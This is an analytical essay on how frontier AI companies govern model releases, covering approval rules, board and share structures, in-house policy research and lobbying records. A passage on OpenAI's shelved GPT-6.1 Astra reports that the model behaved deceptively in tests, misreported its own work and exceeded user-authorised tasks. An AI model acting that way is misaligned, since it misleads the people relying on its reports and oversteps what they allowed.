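At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group would record its finding and recommend stronger safeguards or a limited release, but the chief executive could reject that advice. The framework forbids the company to deploy such a model unless its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so the chief executive could not accept the group's finding and launch anyway without breaking this rule. But the chief executive could decide that the group was wrong about the safeguards and launch on that basis, so the rule limits leaders' justifications for a launch more than their power to launch.

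The launch would not have to wait for the board. The Safety and Security Committee has a right to see how the process works, but the framework sets no deadline for telling it about an objection and does not require a pause while it considers one. Committee members could delay the release if they learned of the dispute in time, and they might well learn of it, because OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation. OpenAI's separate legal framework also requires it to document why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

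Anthropic has no standing advisory group, so the objection would come from the experts who drafted the assessment or the staff who reviewed it. If the Responsible Scaling Officer agrees with the objection, one of the two required approvals is missing, and on a plain reading the chief executive cannot go ahead alone. If the officer agrees with the chief executive, the launch can proceed, and the board and the Trust will receive the critical comments along with the decision.

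The Trust could then ask for an outside review, but reviewers get 30 days to comment, and the policy does not suspend the launch while they work. Unless directors stepped in, the model might be on sale for weeks before the review appeared.

The result changes if the chief executive argues that a competitor already sells a model this dangerous. If that argument is central to Anthropic's case, the company needs approval from its board and the Trust, so more people can refuse than at OpenAI, which requires no extra approval. OpenAI may lower its safeguards in response to a competitor only if it confirms that the competitor has released such a system, judges that lowering them won't meaningfully add to the overall risk, publicly acknowledges the change, and stays more protective than the competitor. These conditions give outsiders more to check than Anthropic's rule does.

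At Google DeepMind, an objection from the AGI Futures Council would not be binding. An objection from the forum that approves releases probably would be, unless a more senior executive could overrule it, and public documents don't show whether one could. At Microsoft, the responsible executives would decide. For Meta, Amazon and xAI, an outsider can identify conditions that should stop the launch but can't identify who would decide the dispute at each stage.

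### Anthropic's board and its shares

Company policies are only one source of authority over a release. Directors can instruct or replace a chief executive, so it also matters who chooses the directors.

Anthropic published a prospectus in autumn 2026 for a planned public sale of shares. It sets out five classes of share, which thezvi describes in a commentary.

| Class | Holder | What it does |
|---|---|---|
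| A | Public investors, among others | Carries a financial interest and votes on ordinary matters |
| N | Google, Amazon and a public benefit fund | Works like Class A without the votes, which return when the holder sells |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects the Class T directors, and has no financial interest |
| F | The founders collectively | A single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters |
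| E | Employees | Votes on special matters, almost entirely in proportion to shares that employees have pledged to charity |

The founders' Class F share keeps 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares Anthropic issues. Google and Amazon, which are large investors, can't vote their Class N shares. An investor who wanted faster releases could complain or sell, but could not outvote the founders, even with the support of every other voting shareholder.

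The Trust votes on few matters, but the directors it elects should make up a majority of the board. It cannot fill one of the seats in that majority without the other side's consent. If the majority depends on that seat, the Trust's control of the board depends partly on that consent.

The founders and employees together can also overrule the Trust. In thezvi's reading, the founders will largely run Anthropic as long as their Class F share lasts, and the Trust will take over only once enough of them have left. The Class E shares expire when the Class F share does.

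This matters for releases because Dario Amodei is both the chief executive and a founder. He approves risk reports and answers to a board whose majority the Trust elects, but he also belongs to the group that can overrule the Trust with the employees' help. The employees could be an effective check if they cared more about safety than the founders did, but they could also side with the founders, particularly if delaying a release threatened the value of their shares.

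The prospectus also provides for a safety and risk committee of the board, which may give a few directors more time to examine models than a full board would have. The Responsible Scaling Policy assigns the approval of marginal-risk cases to the board and the Trust, so it does not give such a committee its own veto.

Trustees' expertise and independence matter as much as their votes. Thezvi thinks the Trust looks like a good body for general corporate governance but not for AI safety. Cuéllar's move from trustee to executive also raises questions about the Trust's independence.

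### OpenAI's foundation and the crisis of November 2023

OpenAI has a non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, instead of a trust. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the foundation has controlled the commercial company through its right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release, is part of the foundation's board and so sits above the commercial company.

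OpenAI formed the committee in May 2024, and its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman. That September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent oversight body chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The change removed a conflict of interest, since Altman would otherwise have helped review his own decisions.

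In the European Union, the legal provider of OpenAI's most capable models is OpenAI Ireland Limited, which has its own board. Its directors oversee severe risks for the purposes of EU rules, but it is unclear whether they could hold back a model in Europe that OpenAI had already launched in the United States.

Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in 2023 tested how much a board's legal power matters in practice. The non-profit's board had the authority to dismiss him as chief executive and did so on 17 November, stating that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, had offered them jobs. Altman returned as chief executive in less than a week, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

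A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded that a breakdown of trust led to the dismissal, and that concerns about product safety did not. Little evidence therefore supports the common description of the crisis as a fight about AI safety, and the crisis is weak evidence about how directors would respond to a dangerous model. It is much better evidence that a board can lose a dispute it has the legal right to win if employees and a major investor oppose it. A board that wanted to stop a release would need to explain its reasons well enough to persuade staff to stay.

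### Google's ordinary board

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a listed company whose board is elected by shareholders rather than by a trust or foundation. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each.

Founders therefore control both Anthropic and Alphabet, but Anthropic also gives an outside body with no financial interest in the company a formal role in choosing directors and in some release decisions. Alphabet's board could presumably order management to hold back a model, as most boards could, but public evidence doesn't show that it has a regular role in such decisions.

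Alphabet's ordinary structure provides a weaker formal check on releases than the more elaborate safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, but that check might also face less commercial pressure. Alphabet earns most of its money from established businesses such as advertising, so releasing one model late is unlikely to threaten its survival. Anthropic and OpenAI have a narrower range of products to sell. Google still has strong reasons to keep up with its competitors, however.

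### The argument from financial pressure

Critics of self-governance often argue that none of these arrangements will hold when a lot of money is at stake. The argument has five premises.

1. A frontier AI company makes large spending commitments that it can meet only with growing revenue or new investment.
2. Delaying a model costs the company revenue and helps its competitors.
3. The people who make the final decision bear those costs, or answer to people who do.
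4. Staff who object have no power to stop them.
5. The people who make the decision can also rewrite the rules.

The conclusion is that internal governance will fail whenever safety and revenue seriously conflict, which is when it matters most.

There is good evidence that companies have made very large spending commitments. Anthropic has agreed to pay for about $450 billion of cloud computing over seven to ten years and can't cancel most of it, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that thezvi quotes. The agreements include $111 billion for Google and $110 billion for Amazon, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the computers. However, Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so it could afford to lose some weeks of sales from one model. The financial pressure would be much more serious if a delay lasted a year, or if investors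 began to expect repeated delays.

OpenAI acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research when it tightened security around its training systems in August 2026. Anthropic declines to promise that it will meet its own recommendations for the industry if other developers don't. It argues that if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own AI research.

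Anthropic's founders do not have to satisfy outside shareholders, since they can outvote them. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against financial returns. But founders normally own large stakes themselves and need lenders, customers and employees, so falling behind competitors would still hurt them.

Whether people who object to a release have any power depends on the company. On paper, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is nearly powerless, though the board committee above it is not. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve a release. For most of the other companies, there is too little public evidence to tell.

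GovAI notes that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. In 2026, the company replaced that commitment with a more flexible policy. Boards have to approve some changes of this kind, but they can face the same pressure as the executives.

The premises give good reason to expect internal governance to weaken as the cost of obeying it rises, but not to conclude that it has no effect when the cost is moderate. The cost is probably moderate for most safety decisions, since a company can usually add a filter, restrict access or run another month of tests without risking bankruptcy.

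The premises also omit the costs of a bad launch, which can include lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers. Safety staff can cite these costs when they argue for a delay, so financial motives sometimes help them. Those motives help less when the harm would fall mostly on people outside the company.

### Influence without a veto

Governance staff inside a company see test results while the company can still change the model. An outside researcher usually reads the system card on launch day, after the company has reserved computing capacity and told its customers about the release.

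People who can't decide whether a model is released can still influence the decision by shaping the evidence for it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can't refuse a launch, but it can ask for laboratory studies or more tests of the safeguards. A chief executive who ignored such a request would do so knowingly and with the request on record. The employees who choose the tests and set the warning scores have influence even earlier, because their choices help determine whether a threshold question comes up at all.

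OpenAI has also given staff the power to stop work during training. It introduced new monitoring after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), alerts about likely violations of critical security boundaries go to safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In the launch procedure, uncertainty leads to a recommendation instead of a pause.

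That incident and the August finding about Astra's cyber capabilities led to longer delays. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its newest models meant for release. In mid-August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff did smaller runs and gathered more evidence. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

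This is the clearest case of a test result changing what a company did. The company's internal rules may not have caused the change, though, because the security incident would have been a reason to stop even without them.

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October and build it into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them.

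The cancellation is evidence against the claim that safety work never affects a product, since OpenAI gave up a planned launch just before its annual developer conference. This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the reports don't establish who made the decision, whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended it, or whether anyone senior had wanted to launch, although Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, publicly explained the reasons for it. A model that misreports its work is also a poor product, so OpenAI may have had commercial as well as safety reasons to cancel.

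In a second case, Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). As chief executive, he already had the authority to delay a launch. The pause shows that a company under heavy financial pressure will sometimes delay a release, but not that anyone below the chief executive could have forced it to.

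No public case matches the worked example, with a dispute between advisers and a chief executive and a record of who won. Such disputes may be rare, or companies may settle them quietly. Outsiders are also more likely to hear that a company held back a model than that it released one over its own experts' objections, because companies have much more reason to announce the former.

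## Policy research inside the companies

Policy researchers at AI companies study subjects such as jobs, security and regulation, and they publish some of what they find. Governments and journalists use this work, partly because the companies have data that nobody else has. But a company has a financial interest in what people believe about these subjects, so readers have to judge whether a paper is research or advocacy.

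When judging a company's policy research, it helps to ask who chose the topic, who can stop publication, and whether results unwelcome to the company ever appear. The choice of topic matters, since a researcher can accurately answer questions that management picked because they were convenient. An outsider can investigate whether unwelcome results appear by reading what a team publishes over several years. Evidence on the other two questions comes mostly from the company and its former employees.

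### The Anthropic Institute

Anthropic created the Anthropic Institute in March 2026 by combining and expanding three research teams: the Frontier Red Team, Societal Impacts and Economic Research. The Institute started with about 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark leads the Institute as Head of Public Benefit.

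Its early hires included Matt Botvinick, a former research director at Google DeepMind, who leads work on AI and the rule of law. The economist Anton Korinek took leave from the University of Virginia to study how very powerful AI could change the economy. Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, joined to connect the economic research with model training.

The research agenda that Anthropic (2026) published on 7 May has four parts:

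- Economic diffusion covers the spread of AI through the economy. One question is how people will become experts if AI takes over the junior jobs in which they used to learn.
- Threats and resilience includes the question of whether AI helps attackers more than defenders.
- "AI systems in the wild" is about the effects on people and institutions, such as what happens to public beliefs when many people consult the same few models.
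- AI-driven R&D is about AI that speeds up research, including research on AI itself. One question is who should be able to slow that process down.

Some of these questions are awkward for a company that sells AI. One is whether AI companies could work with governments to control how quickly AI spreads in each sector, much as central banks use interest rates to control inflation. Anthropic wrote the agenda with the Long-Term Benefit Trust and staff from across the company. The company expects the Institute's findings to influence its decisions and inform the Trust.

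The main argument for doing this research inside a company is access to data. Anthropic has promised to publish more detailed data on how people use its models at work and on how much AI has sped up its own research. An outsider could not produce the data on the research speedup at all.

At the start of December 2026, Anthropic's *Research* page listed 39 posts from the Frontier Red Team, 30 from Societal Impacts and 28 from the economists. Some of these posts predate the Institute. In March, Anthropic published a study in which nearly 81,000 users described their hopes and fears about AI. On its *Societal Impacts* page, Anthropic calls it the largest qualitative study of its kind. Later work includes a review of the evidence on worker retraining programmes, written with an independent researcher, and a long paper on economic scenarios.

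A smaller project let outside researchers choose the questions. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that analyses published by AI companies often answer the companies' own questions. In a pilot, three outside research groups designed studies of how people use Anthropic's Claude models and analysed the data themselves, but they depended on Anthropic to collect it.

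Separate teams handle research and advocacy at Anthropic, but the two have often been close. When the company began a programme of economic research grants in June 2025, Sarah Heck, who now runs Public Policy, explained it to the press (Albergotti, 2025, *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact*). A year later, Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) cited the company's own study of the labour market to support its argument. A company can reasonably base its proposals on its own research, but doing so gives it a reason to care what its economists conclude.

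### OpenAI's policy research teams

OpenAI has closed two teams that did policy research. Miles Brundage ran the older one, which was still called Policy Research in OpenAI's 2023 safety framework and later became AGI Readiness. He advised executives and the board on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI.

Both versions of the team did risk governance as well as research. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage credits them with starting OpenAI's external red teaming programme, in which outsiders look for dangerous behaviour in a model, and with driving the company's first several system cards. They also published papers on frontier AI regulation, AI agents and compute governance (using computing hardware as a means of controlling AI).

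OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, as Brundage was leaving. Fortune (2024) reported that the team's economists moved under a new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and that the remaining staff joined other teams. Brundage worked with Joshua Achiam to transfer some projects to Achiam's new Mission Alignment team.

Sam Altman had announced the team on 25 September 2024. There is little public evidence that it produced any research. OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 and gave Achiam the title of chief futurist. In July, Achiam announced that he was leaving and said he could work on AI safety from outside a frontier company, according to Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga de ejecutivos* (2026).

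Most of the staff stayed at OpenAI after these closures and may have continued their projects, so the closures don't prove that the company wanted less policy research. But a researcher who joins a product or safety team gets a manager with other priorities, and outsiders have more trouble telling who is responsible for the questions the old team studied.

The economic research team, which began as part of AGI Readiness under Pamela Mishkin, survived. Its work includes research on how people use ChatGPT. Lapowsky reports in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* that OpenAI credits Chris Lehane, who runs its lobbying, with pushing to hire Chatterji. Lehane therefore helped choose the person who directs the research, though this doesn't mean that he directs it himself.

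### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Allan Dafoe's governance researchers at Google DeepMind have published papers on how to test models for extreme risks and on what international institutions could govern advanced AI. They have often written with people at universities and non-profits, who provide some protection against interference because they would notice if the company blocked or weakened a paper. The team is also supposed to brief executives, so its papers are probably only part of its work.

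Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI mainly works on risk governance and public policy. It sets company-wide rules for how Microsoft builds and uses AI, and it reviews sensitive uses. Its reports explain those rules, but they aren't independent research on whether the rules work.

### Limits on publication

Brundage gave three reasons for leaving OpenAI. He had already told executives and the board much of what he thought the company needed to do. He wanted to be less biased, and thought the public was right to question policy ideas from people with a financial interest in them. He also wanted more freedom to publish. He considered some limits on publishing reasonable for a company, and had helped write OpenAI's, but wrote that for him the constraints "have become too much".

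Brundage concluded that policy research is better done outside companies more often than safety and security work is. Outside researchers have less access to information, but he expected this disadvantage to be small because he saw little difference in 2024 between the capabilities inside companies and those available to the public. That argument is weaker now that companies use some powerful models internally without releasing them.

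A more serious complaint came from Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI in September 2025 and now works at METR. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to people who spoke to WIRED. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* summarises the WIRED report. At least one other member of the team had also left. Cunningham declined to comment to Lapowsky, so the public has only second-hand accounts of his complaint.

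OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, declined to discuss individual departures and defended the economists' "rigorous analysis". She also said that in Lehane's view, OpenAI must offer solutions as well as point out challenges. A former OpenAI policy researcher described a similar expectation less favourably in *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post that collects accounts from current and former employees. The researcher said getting approval had become harder over several years, and that it was "much harder" to publish a problem without a solution.

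The two accounts roughly agree on the practice but disagree about whether it is good. A company has some reason to avoid alarming people about a problem it doesn't know how to solve. But an economist may find that AI is lowering wages in an occupation years before anyone has a good remedy. If OpenAI withholds such findings until it has a solution, governments will have less time to develop their own.

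The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind's management had made it harder to publish research. Papers on generative AI that the company considered "strategic" faced a six-month embargo, and researchers had to convince several members of staff before they could publish. Former researchers said the company had become especially cautious about papers that could help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. The report was about research in general, so it is unclear how much the rules affect papers on governance.

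The evidence on Anthropic is more favourable but thinner. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes a lead researcher there who said that staff were "generally very free to publish things", and another who said that the company would publish safety research even if doing so hurt it commercially. Neither claimed that Anthropic publishes everything. Their accounts may also be skewed, because people who are content with a company's rules are more likely to stay.

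OpenAI employees also disagree with one another. Leo Gao said that most of OpenAI's research relevant to existential risk is published, while Steven Adler, who has left the company, recalled resistance on several projects that drew attention to such risks. The post suggests that ordinary causes, such as the time it takes to write a good paper, probably explain most unpublished safety work. These accounts are good evidence that companies review what their researchers publish, but they don't identify particular findings that a company suppressed.

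### Counts of company research

Another approach is to count what companies publish. This avoids reliance on former employees, though none of the available counts isolates policy research.

The largest study is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025). It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, an open research database, and the team added others from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They then used an OpenAI model to help identify work on safety and reliability and sort it into eight categories. For much of the analysis, they divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

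Of the 2,540 company papers in the study, 383 (about 15%) were on safety and reliability, compared with 795 of the 6,899 university papers (about 12%). These shares don't suggest that companies neglect safety research in general.

Strauss and colleagues found that company researchers increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of company papers, and 6% of university papers, dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, and the use of AI in medicine or finance. The team argues that companies have financial reasons to avoid studying harms from products they already sell.

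That explanation is plausible, but the count can't establish it. Universities, which don't sell the products, also published little on these subjects, possibly because they lack the data that the companies hold. Companies may also study these harms privately. The count ends a year before the Anthropic Institute opened, and Anthropic's later studies of its users address some of these subjects.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) used a narrower definition and found 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. It included papers that were on the companies' websites or had a first author who worked at one of them. It excluded unpublished research and work the companies had shared in other forms. Because it covered only technical safety research, its count gives a sense of the scale of a neighbouring field, not the number of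 policy papers.

The study that comes closest to measuring interest in policy covers only OpenAI. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) counted keywords in 424 of the company's web articles and 180 of its publications from 2015 to 2025. In the publications, the word "policy" was most prominent from 2017 to 2019 and then declined. Some or most of that early peak may come from OpenAI's heavy work in those years on reinforcement learning, where a "policy" is the rule a system uses to choose its actions, so the decline doesn't necessarily show that the company lost interest in government policy.

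### Two pieces of research compared

Two projects by Anthropic's researchers show how the three questions work in practice. In one, the Frontier Red Team used Claude to search the Firefox browser's source code for security flaws, then tested whether the model could work out how to exploit them, according to Techzine's *Anthropic launches institute for AI risks*. In the other, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) studied how AI could change the American economy by 2030. They published the study in September as *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*.

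The Firefox work clearly served Anthropic's interest by advertising a skill that customers will pay for and supporting the company's argument that powerful models need safeguards. It may well have been good research too, and it was useful to anyone who depends on the browser's security.

The economic paper is a better candidate for unwelcome research. Korinek and colleagues treat the economy as a very large number of tasks, each done by a worker or by capital, such as machines and software, whichever is cheaper. As AI improves, more office and professional tasks move from workers to capital. The displaced workers have to look for work in other occupations, such as construction, and unemployment rises because switching takes time. The paper works through three scenarios without estimating how likely each is.

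| Scenario for 2030 | GDP compared with no AI | Workers' share of income (now about 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | 59.4% |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | 56.1% |
| Extreme | 32.4% higher | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five office and professional workers is unemployed, a possibility few companies would choose to publish about their own product.

Anthropic had a large role in choosing the topic. *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's companion page to the paper, names Clark among the people who helped start the project and credits him with providing direction throughout. The paper carries a notice that its views are the authors' own, but there is no public evidence that they could have released it if Anthropic had objected. Eighteen outside economists, including Cunningham, commented on a draft, and the companion page lists criticisms that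 the team has not yet answered. This openness makes the work easier to challenge, though the reviewers had no power over whether it was published.

The results also may not have been very unwelcome to Anthropic. Dario Amodei had been predicting since 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, so the extreme scenario fits what the company had already told the public. That scenario also implies that Anthropic's technology will be enormously valuable. Anthropic plans to use the model when it develops policy proposals, and Clark immediately used it to give advice. "Policymakers should get ready to spend," he said in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026).

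In the paper, faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. This less dramatic result was probably more awkward for Anthropic, because the company's case for urgency rests partly on the idea that AI will speed up research, including research on AI itself. Korinek and colleagues call the figure a likely lower bound because their model leaves out some ways research and automation could reinforce each other. They published it, and called it surprising, even though several reviewers thought it too low.

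## What the teams say they want and what they push for

Anthropic plans to use its economists' work in policy proposals, and both Anthropic and OpenAI published long sets of proposals in 2026. These proposals set out a company's stated priorities, or what it says it wants from policy. Its revealed priorities are the ones it pursues, as shown by its spending, staffing and positions on particular bills.

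A gap between what a company says it wants and what it pushes for is evidence of bad faith but not proof. A company can want strict rules and still oppose a badly drafted bill. It can also change its mind, so that an old letter contradicts a new policy paper, or accept a weak law because a stronger one would fail. The evidence is stronger if the company repeatedly departs from its stated aims and pushes for whatever burdens it least. Consistency doesn't prove good faith either, since a company's stated aims may suit its business.

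### May the government block a release?

OpenAI (2026) published a public policy agenda on 3 June, covering frontier safety, teenagers, schools, jobs, deepfakes and data centres. The safety part summarises a longer plan dated 2 June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). On 10 June, Anthropic (2026) released its Advanced AI Framework along with *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In the essay, Amodei also wrote about taxes, medical regulation, civil liberties and foreign policy, and promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's proposals on model testing and job losses.

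The two companies would both require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, submit to outside assessment, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and guard their models against theft. Both also want tighter export controls on advanced chips. But they disagree about whether the government should be able to stop the release of a model.

OpenAI's plan says the role of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, would not be "to approve or block deployments". Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers would need it to evaluate their most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards, but developers would decide whether to release the model, and they would publish CAISI's findings and their response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or computers, developers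 could release the model without penalty.

Anthropic proposes that independent evaluators examine a developer's models and publish their own view of the risks. A government agency could act if an evaluator or the developer found a significant risk of catastrophe in one of four areas: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. It could also act if the developer had not published the required documents, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. The agency could fine the developer, bar it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

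The plans differ in who bears the consequences of an incomplete evaluation. OpenAI's lets the developer launch if the government's evaluation is slow, while a rushed evaluation could be grounds for stopping a launch under Anthropic's.

OpenAI has a reasonable argument for its choice. A new agency may struggle to keep up, and an overloaded agency with a veto could hold back useful models for no good reason. But the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that reviewed each provision of the plan, pointed out that the test would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI could keep pace with every frontier release. It also noted that there are only about five frontier labs, so government assessments could be faster and more independent than the private system OpenAI prefers.

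Anthropic's framework is more cautious than Amodei's essay. Amodei compared AI models to aircraft and wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards. The framework calls powers to block releases "possible approaches" and suggests that policymakers could begin with something lighter. It also offers several ways to limit the agency that would hold these powers, such as requiring it to go to court for every remedy and forbidding it to act on its own assessment of the risk. These limits guard against political favouritism, which is a real danger. But a law that adopted all of them would create a much weaker regulator than the aviation authority in Amodei's comparison, which judges for itself whether an aircraft is safe.

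Officials were already slowing releases when the companies published these plans. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6 and was approving access customer by customer. Congress had passed no law setting up such reviews. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) argued in July that "an undefined federal process" would not produce a coherent system. A statute could therefore protect companies from arbitrary decisions as well as give the government more power.

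The positions of Google, Microsoft and Meta on this question are harder to determine. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed ideas of his own in July, which Lehane called "thoughtful". The three companies are easier to compare on measures that required a definite response, such as a European code that Google and Microsoft signed and Meta refused to sign.

### The record on particular measures

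The table gives each company's position on the main measures. "Sought changes" means the company tried to alter a bill before it became law.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Opposed | Sought changes, then leaned in favour | Google and Meta objected |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Sought changes; now supports | Supported | |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Sought changes; now supports | Supported | Leading the Future, an industry-funded political group, campaigned against its sponsor |
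| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Supported | Supported | |
| Federal override of state laws | Supports, once a federal framework exists | Opposes, unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own proposal | Leading the Future supports |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Signed | Signed | Google and Microsoft signed; Meta refused |

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of very large models to assess catastrophic risks and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, opposed it in an August 2024 letter to the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, arguing that such rules should come from Congress. Google and Meta also objected by letter. Anthropic first wrote to ask for amendments, including limits on the state's power to penalise developers before any harm had occurred. It later wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of the amended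 bill probably outweighed its costs.

Amodei now says he had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047. Anthropic had learned from its own safety policy that a fixed list of requirements can take up nearly all of a company's compliance effort and still miss the biggest risks. As of 2026, he thinks the risks are clear enough to justify binding rules. So Anthropic, too, now supports a kind of power it wanted to limit two years earlier.

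SB 53 replaced SB 1047 with lighter rules, mainly about transparency. Anthropic supported it. OpenAI's Lehane wrote to Newsom in August 2025 suggesting that California treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lehane later said that OpenAI had "worked to improve SB 53". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small AI safety non-profit that backed the bill, says OpenAI consistently tried to weaken it.

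The evidence for OpenAI's influence on New York's RAISE Act is better, because Lehane has described it. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, he said that OpenAI's lobbyists had been particularly successful in shaping the California and New York laws through the two governors. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, rewrote the RAISE Act to resemble SB 53 before signing it, and Lehane praised the result. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one stakeholder had engineered the governor's decisions. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile of Lehane by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group hostile to the industry, reports that OpenAI spent nearly $140,000 on lobbying in New York in 2025, but that figure doesn't show what OpenAI asked for.

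Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the other two state laws by requiring third-party audits. Anthropic supported it, and OpenAI endorsed it in May 2026. Calvin told Politico he would have expected OpenAI to push for a version without audits. OpenAI's endorsement is the best evidence against the claim that it always seeks the weakest available rule.

The companies differ more clearly on preemption, the federal override of state laws. OpenAI included preemption in a list of requests that Lehane discussed at the White House in March 2025. It now wants Congress to pass a comprehensive framework first and then override state laws on the same frontier risks. Anthropic would accept an override only if the federal law were at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own proposal, and only for the specific functions Congress had taken over. Companies that complied with the federal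 law could still face lawsuits under state law.

These conditions matter because parts of a federal system would take years to build. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that if Congress overrode state laws early, those laws could disappear before the federal tests, definitions and assessors existed. OpenAI's plan describes the override in far more detail than the methods that would have to replace the state rules, though it doesn't call for a gap between the two.

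Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that some Democrats feared Republicans would push a bill of their choosing through Congress before the new members took their seats in January. A company that supports an override in principle can therefore have a large effect by choosing which bill to endorse and when.

The EU Code of Practice is a voluntary code that helps developers show they comply with Europe's AI Act. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced in July 2025 that Meta would not sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. OpenAI says it was the first US company to sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is stronger evidence of what a company wants than a policy paper because it commits the company to do something, though the Act also applies to companies that refuse to sign.

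### OpenAI, from licensing to "speed limits"

OpenAI has changed its public position more than once. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a Senate committee that companies should need a licence to develop large language models. This would have let the government block a company from developing them by refusing it a licence. Altman later backed away from the idea, according to Lapowsky.

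OpenAI went on to oppose SB 1047 in 2024, which surprised some longstanding staff, who considered the bill fairly light. A group of them signed an open letter supporting it, and Kwon sent staff a note encouraging them to sign if they wanted to. The company also reportedly suspended plans to expand its San Francisco offices while it urged Newsom to veto the bill. Lapowsky quotes a former employee who compared the policy team to a bulldog that had got "too far off leash". OpenAI points out that it opposed the bill before Lehane took charge of policy, so he alone can't explain the change.

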